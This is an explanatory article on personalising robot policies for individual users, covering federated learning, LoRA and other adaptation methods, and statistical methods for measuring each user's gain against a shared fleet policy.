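# Personalised robot policies: the gain for each user and the drift from shared objectives

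## Personal robot policies and how robots learn together

A robot policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does. A personal policy is a version adapted to one user, home or workplace, through further training on that user's data or some other lasting change in behaviour. It normally starts from a shared policy, which every robot in a fleet begins from or helps to train. Research papers tend to call this shared policy the global model. Adaptation can make a robot more useful to its owner, but it can also make the policy worse for other people or lead the robot to break a rule its maker meant for the whole fleet.

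The Flourish 1 is a consumer product of this kind. Flourish Robots (2026) announced it on September 29, 2026, at a price of $3,555. It has two arms on a wheeled base, stands 1.09 metres tall and lifts about 1.5 kg. According to the company's account in Digitec's *Flourish 1*, the owner first enters the steps of a chore in a phone app, for example driving to the front door, picking up the shoe and putting it in the closet. The owner then guides the robot through the chore several times from different starting positions in the room, which takes about 30 minutes. About an hour later, the robot should be able to do the chore alone. The founder, Antoine Marcel, explains in the podcast interview *Un robot domestique qui apprend vos tâches en 30 minutes* that a joystick in the app drives the base while the arm copies the phone's movements, and that the company then adapts a model to that one task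 in that one home. Koetsier (2026), in *This $3,555 Humanoid Robot Is Slow, Basic, Cheap. Mission Accomplished*, contrasts this approach with the attempt to build a single universal AI for every household.

Owners can also use a "Robot Store" to share what their robots have learned. Digitec notes that Flourish has not yet explained how well a shared routine works in a home with a different layout. The layout could matter because the robot memorises where its owner's cabinets are.

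So far, all of this is based on the maker's claims. Erculisse (2026), in *Ce robot français à 3100 € range vos vêtements, arrose vos plantes*, gives a success rate of 80%. Digital Trends' *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* notes that the announcement does not establish how often a person has to step in, or what happens when the shoes are somewhere else the next morning. The first 50 units should reach buyers in December 2026, and Marcel calls that series a form of beta test. Even if the robot does succeed 80% of the time in the homes that supplied the demonstrations, that would not be the rate for a neighbour who downloads the routine.

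### From demonstrations to a policy

A policy takes in the robot's own state (such as its joint angles), its sensor data and any instruction, and outputs actions. This can be written as a = π_θ(o), where o is all the inputs at a given moment, a is the action and θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many current robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs a series of robot actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023 after training a multimodal language model to generate robot actions directly. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* uses π0.5 as its example, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025 and whose weights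 are freely available. The article leaves open whether VLAs will remain the main way of controlling robots.

Most of the training happens before the robot reaches a customer. The network first learns from text and images, then from large collections of robot recordings. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 hours of these recordings for π0.5 and roughly 100 hours for SmolVLA, a much smaller open model. According to the paper, a pretrained VLA still needs further training for each new robot, environment or task, on demonstrations from the place where it will work.

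The usual way to use demonstrations is imitation learning, which Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains in its simplest form, behavioural cloning. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control. The system records, moment by moment, what the cameras saw, how the robot stood and what it did next. In training, the policy receives the first two and predicts the third. A loss function ℓ puts a number on the difference between prediction and recording, and the training program shifts the weights a little in the direction that makes the number smaller. Over n recorded moments the aim is to minimise

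L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(π_θ(o_i), a_i).

Nothing in this formula refers to whether the dishes ended up clean. The policy learns to do what the person did, clumsy detours included.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy using scores instead of recorded demonstrations. The robot attempts the task, a reward function or a human judge rates the attempt, and training makes higher-rated behaviour more likely. This removes the need for demonstrations, but someone has to write down or express what counts as good, and training then optimises the policy for whatever the score measures.

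Fine-tuning is further training, by either method, that starts from trained weights instead of random ones and uses a smaller, more specific dataset. Half an hour of one owner's demonstrations is 1/20,000 of π0.5's 10,000 hours, so nearly everything the personal policy can do comes from pretraining.

### One round of federated averaging

Suppose three kitchen robots of the same model, in homes A, B and C, run a shared policy. Their owners have recorded 200 demonstrations in home A and 100 each in B and C. The robots would learn more from all 400 than from any one set, but the recordings show the insides of people's homes. *FedVLA* (Miao, Chang et al., 2025) warns that collecting them in the cloud could expose personal preferences and sensitive health conditions.

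Federated learning is a way to train on such data without collecting it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it for phones, with keyboard prediction and photo selection as the intended uses. Each participant with its own private data is a client; here, a home. Their standard method, federated averaging or FedAvg, repeats one round many times:

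1. The server picks some of the clients at random and broadcasts the current shared weights, w_t, to them.
2. Each client k trains that copy on its own data, typically for several passes, and arrives at its own weights, w_k.
3. Each client uploads w_k (or just the change from w_t) and the number of examples it used, n_k. The recordings stay where they are.
4. The server takes the weighted average, w_(t+1) = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k, where n is the total number of examples, and the next round starts from there.

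Suppose one weight in the shared model is 0.50 when the round begins. Local training moves it to 0.70 in home A and 0.40 in home B, and leaves it at 0.50 in home C. Home A holds half the data and the other two hold a quarter each, so the new shared value is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.575. Home B gets back a higher value than it started with, even though training on its own data lowered the weight. Local training pulls each client's model towards its own optimum, which researchers call client drift, and over many rounds this can make the average worse.

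The broadcast in step 1 matters because the average of two neural networks can be useless. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two networks began from different random weights, but when they began from the same random weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Robots in a fleet that starts from one pretrained policy already share their starting weights.

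Federated learning does not guarantee secrecy either. McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple model based on word counts, the update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. They add that user data is harder to recover from updates to a large network, though attacks remain possible.

Li, Er and colleagues (2026), in *Co-VLA*, use a different rule to combine the clients' work. They train a shared VLA with a consensus method from optimisation theory, in which each client keeps its own copy of the weights and the algorithm draws the copies towards agreement during training. They report results comparable to training on pooled data. Like FedAvg, the method aims at one policy for everybody.

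### How homes differ

If the 400 demonstrations were split among the three homes at random, each home's data would be a small sample of the whole, and the average would raise few problems. Data from real homes differ more than random samples would. These differences are called heterogeneity, and four kinds matter for robots.

Robots do different tasks in different homes. The robot in home A only loads the dishwasher, while the one in home B mostly wipes the table, so neither set of demonstrations covers the other's chore. The robots' surroundings also differ. Home C has a dark worktop with glare from a lamp, so the same white plate looks different to the camera there.

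Robots can also differ in their hardware and operators. Two robots of the same model may leave the factory with their wrist joints zeroed at slightly different angles, and one owner may guide the arm in slow arcs while another jerks it straight to the cup. Duan and colleagues measured such differences on low-cost SO-101 arms at three sites. In the demonstrations from two of the sites, the target angles for wrist rotation were 101.8 degrees apart and did not overlap, although every arm was the same model. Averaging across the three sites produced a policy that stacked cubes in 43.3% of trials, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained on the pooled demonstrations. In simulation, where the clients used the same robot and differed only in their tasks, federated π0.5 had matched pooled training, scoring 97.5% where pooled training scored 97.0%. Duan and colleagues think the arms' calibration and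 the operators' habits are the likely cause of the gap on the real arms. Cameras, lighting and backgrounds also varied between the sites, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

Their list doesn't include preference, since the task at every site was to stack the same cubes in the same way. Differences in preference are hard to avoid in a kitchen. For example, the owner of home A wants cups on the shelf with the rim down, while the owner of home C wants them rim up.

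This last kind is harder for a shared policy than it looks. A large enough network can in principle adjust to a dark worktop, because the camera image shows which kitchen the robot is in. But if two owners with similar kitchens give the same instruction and want different results, the same input has two right answers and the policy can return only one. More data from both homes will not help. The policy needs some information about whose cup it is holding, or each home needs its own policy. A miscalibrated wrist can cause the same problem when nothing in the robot's input reveals the error.

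### Where the personal part can sit

The most thorough option is to let local training change all the weights, so each home has its own complete policy. For π0.5, Duan and colleagues count 3.62 billion weights, or 7.24 gigabytes per copy. Local training can then change any skill in the policy, including in unwanted ways.

A second option is to personalise some layers and share the others. Miao and colleagues divide their policy into a stem that processes the inputs, a middle trunk, and a head that produces the actions. The server combines only the trunks, and each home keeps its own stem and head. Duan and colleagues tried similar splits and found that SmolVLA's success rate on the clients' own tasks was 85.75% when each client kept its own action head, against 75.25% when the whole policy was shared. The two larger models they tested did not improve. The shared portion, used as a policy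 by itself, scored 0% in every configuration they evaluated, so a new home joining the fleet would have no working policy to start from.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. A layer of a neural network is essentially a large table of numbers, a matrix W. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, and training changes only A and B. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 64 (the width of B) has about 262,000, a sixteenth as many. Duan and colleagues' add-on for all of π0.5 takes up 0.24 gigabytes, a thirtieth the size of the full model. A robot maker could store one add-on for each customer, and an owner could switch theirs off to return to the unchanged shared policy.

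The add-on's narrow shape also limits how far it can move the policy. When Duan and colleagues trained LoRA add-ons across a whole simulated fleet, π0.5 did no worse than with full fine-tuning, but SmolVLA fell from 75.25% with full fine-tuning to 55.25% with LoRA. They attribute the difference to pretraining, because a model with weaker pretraining has to change more to learn a new task.

Finally, the personal part can sit outside the network, in a stored memory of preferences. The robot keeps a note such as "cups go rim down" and adds it to the instruction each time it puts a cup away, without changing the network's weights. The owner can read, correct or delete the note, which supplies the information a shared policy lacks about whose cup this is. This works only for preferences that someone can put into words and that the policy already has the skill to carry out, so a note cannot teach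 an arm to grip a new kind of handle.

### The user's objective and the shared objective

To say whether a personal policy is better, one has to say by whose standard. Write τ for everything that happens in one attempt at a chore, and R_k(τ) for the score that user k would give it. The user's objective is the expected score of a policy π when it runs in that user's home:

J_k(π) = E[R_k(τ)], with τ produced by π in home k.

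The gain for user k is then J_k(π_k) − J_k(π_G), the personal policy's score minus the shared policy's score, with both measured in that user's home and by that user's standard.

The shared objective, J_G(π), is the expected score by a standard set for the whole fleet. In FedAvg, McMahan and colleagues minimise f(w) = Σ_k (n_k / n) F_k(w), where F_k(w) is the average loss on client k's data. Replacing losses with scores gives a weighted average of the users' objectives, J_G(π) = Σ_k p_k J_k(π), where each home's weight p_k is its share of the data. Home A has half the demonstrations, so it has half the weight. A maker might prefer to weight every home equally, or to set a standard that does not depend on the owners' wishes, such as a safety rule.

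Suppose the maker of the three kitchen robots has a rule of that sort, that knives go into the dishwasher basket with the point down. The owner of home A thinks they wash better point up and demonstrates it that way. Let J_G be the share of loads, across the fleet's kitchens, in which every knife points down. With invented numbers, local training might raise J_A, the score by this owner's standard, from 0.70 to 0.90, while J_G falls from 0.98 under the shared policy to 0.10 under the personal one. The owner of home A sees only the rise in J_A. If home B, where a small child helps to unload, installs the routine from a store, it also gets the lower J_G, meaning more loads with knives pointing up.

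## How to measure the gain for one user

In the knife example, the owner of home A gained 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. With a real robot, J_A is unknown, so an evaluator has to estimate the gain by running both policies in the kitchen, scoring each attempt by the owner's standard and subtracting one average from the other. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison policy and the number of attempts per policy.

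A test that ignores a user's preferences can completely miss a policy's failure to follow them. On *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a simulated benchmark for personalised manipulation, π0.5 succeeded in 97.6% of attempts when the tasks had no preference attached. The rate fell to 19.12% when the policy had to follow a user profile, which could change the object the robot was supposed to handle. Personalisation could therefore add at most 2.4 points to plain task success, but more than 80 points to success by the users' own standards.

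### The choice of baseline

The shared policy is the usual baseline, but any other policy b can take its place:

g_k(b) = J_k(π_k) − J_k(b).

The gain for one user depends on which policy the adapted policy is compared with. Comparing it with the shared policy shows whether the adapted robot is better than the robot as delivered. Comparing it with a policy trained only on the user's data shows how much the rest of the fleet contributed. Comparing it with a policy trained on everybody's pooled recordings shows how much performance is lost by keeping the recordings at home. The adapted policy can also be compared with a shared policy given the same amount of extra training on other people's data, which separates the effect of this user's data from the effect of more training.

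In *Splat2Act*, Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues (2026) scanned rooms with a phone and built simulated copies of them, in which a scripted program generated demonstrations for a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,024 demonstrations from 101 scenes, and the resulting model can serve as a shared policy. To make each personal policy, they trained this model further on about 500 demonstrations from a single scene, in which the robot picked up three of the user's objects (a pill bottle, a can of Spam and a can of tomato soup). The personal policies picked up the right object in 47.5% of 40 test configurations in a scene called Office and 51.4% of 35 in one called Conference. The table compares these two scores with three baselines.

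| Baseline | Office score | Gain in Office | Conference score | Gain in Conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy from 101 scenes | 37.5% | +10.0 | 40.0% | +11.4 |
| π0.5 trained only on this scene's 500 demonstrations | 45.0% | +2.5 | 42.9% | +8.6 |
| Shared policy trained further on the other scene | 25.0% | +22.5 | 37.1% | +14.3 |

Of the 22.5 points gained in Office, 12.5 arose because training on the Conference data lowered the shared policy's Office score from 37.5% to 25.0%. The comparison behind the 2.5 points is also unfair, because the personal policy had trained on about 1,500 demonstrations and the policy it was compared with on about 500. When Ye and colleagues gave an Office-only policy another 1,024 demonstrations from the same scene, with other objects, it reached 62.5%. Against that baseline, the policy that started from the 101 scenes has a gain of −15 points.

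Unequal training also affects comparisons with pooled data. In Li and colleagues' tests, each federated client took 1.5 times as many training steps as the pooled baseline. With ten clients working at once, federated training processed about 15 times as many samples as the baseline.

Miao and colleagues treat pooled training as an upper bound on performance. This is reasonable for the average over a fleet whose tasks are compatible, but it does not hold for every user. Where owners' wishes conflict, as with the cups in homes A and C, a personal policy can outperform the pooled one.

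Giving every method the same generic practice can keep the effect of that practice out of the measured gain. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) presents a method that helps a robot pick out its user's own objects. For the tests, the policy π0.5 was first trained on data from the environment that contained none of those objects and no personalised instructions. The new method and all its competitors used the resulting policy, so familiarity with the surroundings cannot explain the difference between them.

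A large gain is easier to achieve from a weak starting point. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) compares ways to predict the preferences of four groups of synthetic users. A single shared model began with lower accuracy than a set of group-specific models in every group, and with less than 40% in two of them. After about ten local updates, it was ahead in all four, but the size of its gain alone would not have shown this. In Duan and colleagues' study, SmolVLA clients with their own action heads scored 85.75 points higher than the shared portion alone, which does not work by itself, but only 10.5 points higher than the fully shared policy. Readers can tell whether a large gain reflects a weak starting point if a study reports the scores before and after adaptation as well as the difference.

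### Separate data for training and testing

A policy trained on a user's recordings will usually predict those recordings well, whether or not it has learned the chore, so its accuracy on them can be misleading. *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (Pillutla, Malik and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which models predicted the next word in posts on the website Stack Overflow, with 1,000 users as clients. Fine-tuning the whole model for each user raised the average test accuracy from 23.82% to 25.20%. Accuracy on the training data rose for every user, but for some users the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the shared model on text left out of training.

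Most of the users whose results got worse had few training samples, but so did many of those with the largest improvements. Personalising only the output layer also made results worse for some users, and common remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not prevent this. The percentages come from a small language model and do not carry over to robots, but the cause, fitting a large network to very little data, could easily apply to a robot policy personalised on half an hour of demonstrations.

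Each user's data needs one part for adaptation and another for testing. *Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for personalised federated learning, splits each test client's examples into equal halves. For Stack Overflow, it uses the older half for training and the newer half for testing. A split by time also makes sense in a home, because demonstrations from one evening share the same light and clutter, and a random split would put nearly identical moments in both parts.

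Held-out recordings are not enough for robots, because they only show how well a policy predicts what a person did. To measure J_k, the robot has to attempt the chore from starting positions that were not in the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues kept their test configurations separate from the training ones for this reason. Duan and colleagues tested increasing departures from the training data in simulation, taking 258 cube layouts from that data and then shifting the cubes by up to 1, 3 or 5 centimetres.

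Even with fresh trials, picking the best result can create an apparent gain. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments. Suppose ten checkpoints all succeed 80% of the time, like the shared policy, and each gets 50 attempts. The best of the ten will score about 88% on average, by luck alone. A study that compares this score with a single test of the shared policy will typically report a gain of about 8 points, even though the checkpoint is no better.

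Duan and colleagues report each simulated result as the best score over the rounds they evaluated. Their scores come from 400 episodes, so luck matters much less, but it could still account for the half-point lead of federated π0.5 over pooled training, because the pooled baseline was a single published checkpoint rather than the best of several. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of trials and reporting its score on another would avoid this problem.

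Using the test results to choose each user's setting has the same effect. *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?* (Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık, 2026) compared six depths of personalisation, from no local training to training all the weights, on small image and heart-signal datasets. The score was accuracy minus a penalty for computing, memory and communication. The reference was an "oracle" that picked each client's best depth after seeing all the scores. Using only the shared model fell 28.2% short of the oracle, but using the best single depth for all clients fell only 6.5% short. Part of that 6.5% is probably luck too, since the oracle picked the highest measured scores. A method that tailors the amount of training to each user should therefore be tested against a single well-chosen amount for everyone, which is harder to beat than the shared model.

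### Summaries over a fleet

With K users there are K gains, and a single average hides most of them. Four summaries cover the main concerns:

- The mean gain, (1/K) Σ_k g_k.
- The spread, usually the standard deviation of the gains.
- The worst tenth, meaning the average gain among the 10% of users who did worst. In a fleet of 20 homes, that is two homes.
- The share of users made worse, meaning the fraction with g_k < 0.

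These measures come from work on phones, text and images. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) tested personal versions of the next-word predictor in Google's phone keyboard. Each phone received the shared model and set aside the newest 20% of its owner's text. It measured the shared model's accuracy on that text, trained the model on the other 80%, measured again, and sent the results to the server. The server could then plot a histogram of the gains without receiving anyone's text.

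More than 300,000 phones reported results. The shared model predicted 16.6% of words correctly on average. The best training setting raised that average by 2.4 points, and another lowered it by 1.9. One comparison was between two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The mean gain was 1.8 points with a rate of 0.1 and 1.5 points with a rate of 1.0. But the histograms showed that 39% of users gained at least 2 points with the higher rate, against 29% with the lower one, and that large losses were also more common with the higher rate. Wang and colleagues considered neither setting clearly better.

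Wu and colleagues trained a shared model with FedAvg, fine-tuned it for each test client and compared the two models on that client's held-out examples. Their benchmark includes, as a standard metric, the share of clients for whom the fine-tuned model performed worse than the shared one.

| Dataset and task | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after | Clients made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, handwritten characters | 84.4% | 90.3% | 5.2% |
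| Landmarks, photographs | 56.4% | 77.3% | 5.6% |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 26.9% | 28.2% | 14% |
| TedMulti, next word in English or Spanish | 16.0% | 16.2% | 40% |

In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.1 gave higher mean accuracy than a rate of 0.25, but the higher rate left fewer clients worse off. Faster training isn't necessarily safer, because when they plotted both measures over a range of learning rates, the share of harmed clients tended to be lower at small rates. Whoever tunes the training has to decide which measure to optimise, and Wu and colleagues tuned the results in the table for the mean.

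Average accuracy can fall even when most clients gain from personalisation. *Flow* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2022) reports, for several methods, how many clients do better with their personal model than with the shared one. With HypCluster, 80.46% of clients did better on Stack Overflow, yet mean accuracy fell from 23.75% to 22.43%. Either the remaining clients lost a lot, or the mean gives more weight to clients with more data. The paper also states that personalisation hurts up to 31% of clients, but that figure counts every client that did not improve, including those whose two models tied. Ties are common when a client has few test examples, so a study should count them separately.

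More recent work often reports the scores of the worst-served clients. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) gives the mean accuracy, the accuracy of the worst client and that of the bottom fifth, all averaged over 11 experimental setups. The FedBABU method had a mean of 87.58%, but its worst client got 55.32%. The FedCE method had a lower mean, 85.03%, but its worst client got 78.73%. *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) counts the clients below a chosen accuracy in each training round. These scores don't measure gain, which also depends on each client's starting accuracy. The client at 55.32% may have started at 40% and gained more than any other, or it may have started at 80% and lost accuracy.

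*Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) compares the worst client's result with two baselines, on text data. On its scale, a model trained only on the client's own data scores 0% and the FedAvg model scores 100%. For the worst client, personal models pulled towards the shared model during training scored 12% on one dataset and 4% or 5% on two others. They did better than local training but much worse than the shared model, so the sign of the gain again depends on the baseline. However, the study's main score was competence on the global task, and the clients had as few as twenty examples each.

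Duan and colleagues tested a personal robot policy for each of eight clients. They scored each policy on 50 simulated attempts spread across that client's own five tasks, then averaged over all 400 attempts. A separate gain for each client would have been very noisy, because it would have rested on only 50 attempts.

### How many trials one user needs

Suppose the shared policy and the personal policy each get 50 attempts in home A, and both succeed about 80% of the time. The standard error of one success rate is

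√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057.

When two independent success rates each have a standard error of 0.057, their difference has a standard error of √(0.057² + 0.057²) = 0.08. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far, or about 16 points, on either side of the measured gain. If the owner counts 40 successes in 50 trials with the shared policy and 45 in 50 with the personal one, the measured gain is 10 points, and the interval runs from about −4 to +24. It is slightly narrower than 16 points either side because the standard error is smaller at a 90% success rate than at 80%.

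Many robot tests are smaller than that. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses 10 attempts per task and warns that a single success rate near 50% is then uncertain by about 30 points either way. It recommends at least 100 attempts for claims about one task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 83.2%. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) found a trial count in only 70 of 113 papers, though he may have overlooked some. In Ye and colleagues' Office scene, the 10-point gain over the shared policy is the difference between 19 successes and 15 in 40 configurations. If those configurations counted as independent trials for each policy, the gain would be uncertain by about 22 points either way.

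To plan a test, one starts from the gain it should detect. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases and detect a real difference in 80%. The number of trials per policy is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.01 = 196, or about 200, attempts with each policy. A rise from 60% to 70% takes more, 356 according to *Physical AI*, because measured success rates vary more when the true rate is near one half.

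If one attempt takes three minutes including the reset, 400 attempts take 20 hours. That is 40 times as long as the half hour an owner spends teaching a Flourish 1 a chore. With 50 attempts per policy, the test would detect the rise from 80% to 90% less than a third of the time. When it did, the measured gain would be too large, because only a gain of about 14 points or more would be statistically significant.

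All these calculations assume independent attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated robot does one job after another without a reset, notes that each job depends on the state the previous ones left behind. It recommends treating a whole run as the unit of analysis, or at least accounting for the dependence within it. In a kitchen, a plate left in the wrong place can spoil the robot's next three attempts, and lamplight affects every attempt in an evening. Ten attempts on each of five evenings therefore give the owner less information than 50 attempts on 50 different days.

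Training also introduces variation, because retraining on the same demonstrations with a different random seed can produce a policy with a different success rate. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study on a low-cost arm, tests whether results differ across seeds and repeated runs by more than chance would explain. For the owner, only the policy on the robot matters, but a maker who wants to know whether half an hour of teaching usually helps has to repeat the training as well as the trials.

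### Paired trials

The most direct way to save trials is to run both policies from the same starting positions. The tester marks where the cup stands, lets one policy try, puts the cup back and lets the other try. Easy positions, where both succeed, and hopeless ones, where both fail, then cancel out. Only the pairs with different outcomes carry information about the gain. If the personal policy alone succeeds in b of n pairs and the shared policy alone in c, the gain is

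g = (b − c)/n.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* uses the exact McNemar test for such pairs. If the policies were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as that between b and c. The keyboard study's results were already paired, because both models predicted the same words.

How many attempts pairing saves depends on how often the two policies' outcomes differ. Suppose only the personal policy succeeds at 12% of positions, and only the shared one succeeds at 2%. The gain is again 10 points, but about 110 pairs are enough to detect it, so the robot makes about 220 attempts instead of 400. If the two outcomes at a position were unrelated, they would differ in 26% of pairs, and the test would need about 200 pairs, which is as many attempts as without pairing.

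Pairing assumes that the outcome depends heavily on the starting position. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* checks this by testing one checkpoint twice on the same placements and counting how many outcomes change. If many do, pairing will not help much. The tester must also be able to restore each position accurately. The two policies should take turns going first, so that a fading battery or an owner who is getting better at guiding the robot does not favour one of them.

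Graded scores and sequential tests can also reduce the number of trials needed. Duan and colleagues record whether the gripper touched the cube, carried it over the target or completed the stack, which separates a near miss from a total failure. In a sequential test, the evaluator checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores. The stopping rule has to be set before testing starts, since an owner who keeps testing until the personal policy is ahead will often find a gain that isn't there.

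### Pooling across users

A maker that records 50 attempts per policy in each of 20 homes has 1,000 attempts per policy. If the personal policies and the shared policy all succeed about 80% of the time, the interval for the average gain over these homes is only about 3.5 percentage points either way. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools robot trials across tasks in a similar way, adding up all successes and failures to estimate one success rate, and notes that this treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable. Full pooling is a good way to measure the fleet's average gain, but it doesn't measure the gain in any one home.

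Partial pooling is a compromise between one average for everybody and a separate estimate for each home. It assumes that the true gains vary around a fleet mean μ with standard deviation τ, and that each measured gain ĝ_k misses the true one by a random error with standard deviation s. The estimate for home k is then

g̃_k = μ + B(ĝ_k − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + s²).

If the trials are noisy compared with the real differences between homes, B is small and the estimate stays close to the fleet mean. As the number of trials per home grows, B approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the home's own result.

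If s is 8 points, as with 50 attempts per policy, and true gains vary between homes with a standard deviation of 6 points, then B = 36/(36 + 64) = 0.36. With a mean gain of 5 points, a measured loss of 10 points in home 7 becomes an estimate of 5 + 0.36 × (−15) = −0.4 points, or roughly no change. The 95% interval narrows from about 16 points either way to about 9. Using home 7's data alone, an interval that narrow would take nearly 140 attempts per policy.

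It is hard to count the users made worse off. If the true gains in this example follow a bell curve with this mean and spread, 20% of homes are worse off. Counting the homes with a negative measured gain gives 31%, because noise makes some homes that gained appear to have lost. Counting negative estimates after partial pooling gives only 8%, because pooling moves the estimates for most of the worse-off homes towards the mean. An accurate count has to come from the estimated curve. Similar noise probably accounts for some of the 40% that Wu and colleagues found on TedMulti. They name small evaluation sets as one reason why clients appear to lose from fine-tuning, and when they tested the same models on fewer examples, the measured gains varied more.

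Partial pooling also assumes that nothing known in advance sets one home apart, and that there are enough homes to estimate μ and τ. Both assumptions can fail for the user who most needs a reliable answer. If home 7 has a steel worktop that reflects glare into the camera and the other 19 have wooden ones, its loss of 10 points may be real, but the formula will treat most of it as random variation. The maker could pool home 7 only with other homes that have steel worktops, if there are any, or run more trials in home 7.

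## When local adaptation helps, in theory and on robots

The partial-pooling formula for measured gains also works for the policy itself. An owner's demonstrations are noisy evidence of what that owner wants, and the shared policy is a reasonable guess about what any owner wants. Partial pooling uses both, whereas a robot that learns only from the demonstrations or keeps the shared policy unchanged uses just one. A model with one adjustable setting shows the loss from each of those two choices and which users are worse off.

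### A model with one setting

Suppose the setting is how far from the counter's edge the robot puts down a cup. User k's ideal distance is c_k, which varies across users with mean μ and variance t². Each user demonstrates the placement n times. People don't place cups exactly where they intend to, so each demonstration misses c_k by a random amount with variance s². The error of a setting is its squared distance from c_k.

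If the fleet is large enough to know μ, a robot that uses μ for everybody has an expected error of t². The average of the user's own demonstrations, x̄_k, has an expected error of s²/n. A mix of the two,

ĉ_k = μ + w(x̄_k − μ),

has an expected error of (1 − w)²t² + w²s²/n. Raising w brings the setting closer to this user's ideal but also lets in more of the noise. The best weight is w = t²/(t² + s²/n), and the error is then 1/(1/t² + n/s²).

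Suppose users' ideal cup positions vary with a standard deviation of t = 1 cm, and each user gives four demonstrations that vary around their ideal with a standard deviation of s = 2 cm. The shared setting and the user's local average then both have an expected squared error of 1 cm², and the best mix of the two has an error of 0.5 cm². That mix weights them equally, so the robot puts the cup midway between the fleet's usual spot and the user's average demonstrated spot.

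Some users are better off with the shared setting. A user whose ideal is exactly μ has no error with it and an expected error of 0.25 with the mix, because some of the noise in the demonstrations ends up in the setting. For a user whose ideal is d centimetres from μ, the mix changes the expected error from d² to 0.25d² + 0.25, which is an increase whenever d is below 0.58. If the ideals follow a bell curve, that applies to 44% of users. Their expected error rises by at most 0.25, while that of a user 2 cm from the mean falls from 4 to 1.25, and the average gain across all users is clearly positive.

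More demonstrations reduce that share slowly. In every row of the table, the shared setting has an expected error of 1.

| Demonstrations per user | Error of local data alone | Error of the best mix | Weight on local data | Users worse off with the mix than with the shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 32% |
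| 64 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.94 | 19% |

If the ideals and the noise both follow bell curves, no other rule based on the same demonstrations has a lower average error than the mix. The robot cannot identify the users near the mean and treat them differently, because its only information about them is their demonstrations, which the mix already uses.

Training can produce such a mix by fitting the local data with an added penalty of λ times the squared distance from the shared weights. In the cup example, the best λ is s²/(n t²), which equals 1 for four demonstrations. *Ditto* (2020), which describes a personalisation method with this kind of penalty, derives the same formula for linear regression and proves that no federated method can be more accurate on that problem. The same λ also gives the lowest variance in test loss across devices of any λ. More even results can still leave some users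 worse off than before, as happens here to users near μ.

The model assumes that a compromise between users' preferences is usable. But if half the owners want cups rim up and half want them rim down, the mean of 0 and 180 degrees is 90, which puts the cup on its side. In this case the variance between users is so large that the formula puts almost all the weight on local data after a single demonstration. Tolerances also depend on the task. A cup half a centimetre from its ideal spot may not bother anybody, in which case the small losses near the mean would not matter, but the same error can make a gripper miss a handle.

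### When to pool and when to train alone

In the cup example, the shared setting does better than local data when t² is smaller than s²/n, and worse when t² is larger. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove a similar result for models with many weights. They consider m clients with N training examples in total. They measure heterogeneity by R², the average squared distance between each client's best weights and the mean of those weights, which corresponds to t². They score a method by its excess risk, the amount by which a client's expected loss exceeds the expected loss with that client's best weights.

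The excess risk of FedAvg is at most of order 1/N + R². For purely local training it is of order m/N, which is 1/n if every client has n examples. Chen and colleagues also show that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than 1/N + R² when R² is below about m/N, or better than m/N when R² is above it, so FedAvg is optimal below that threshold and purely local training is optimal above it.

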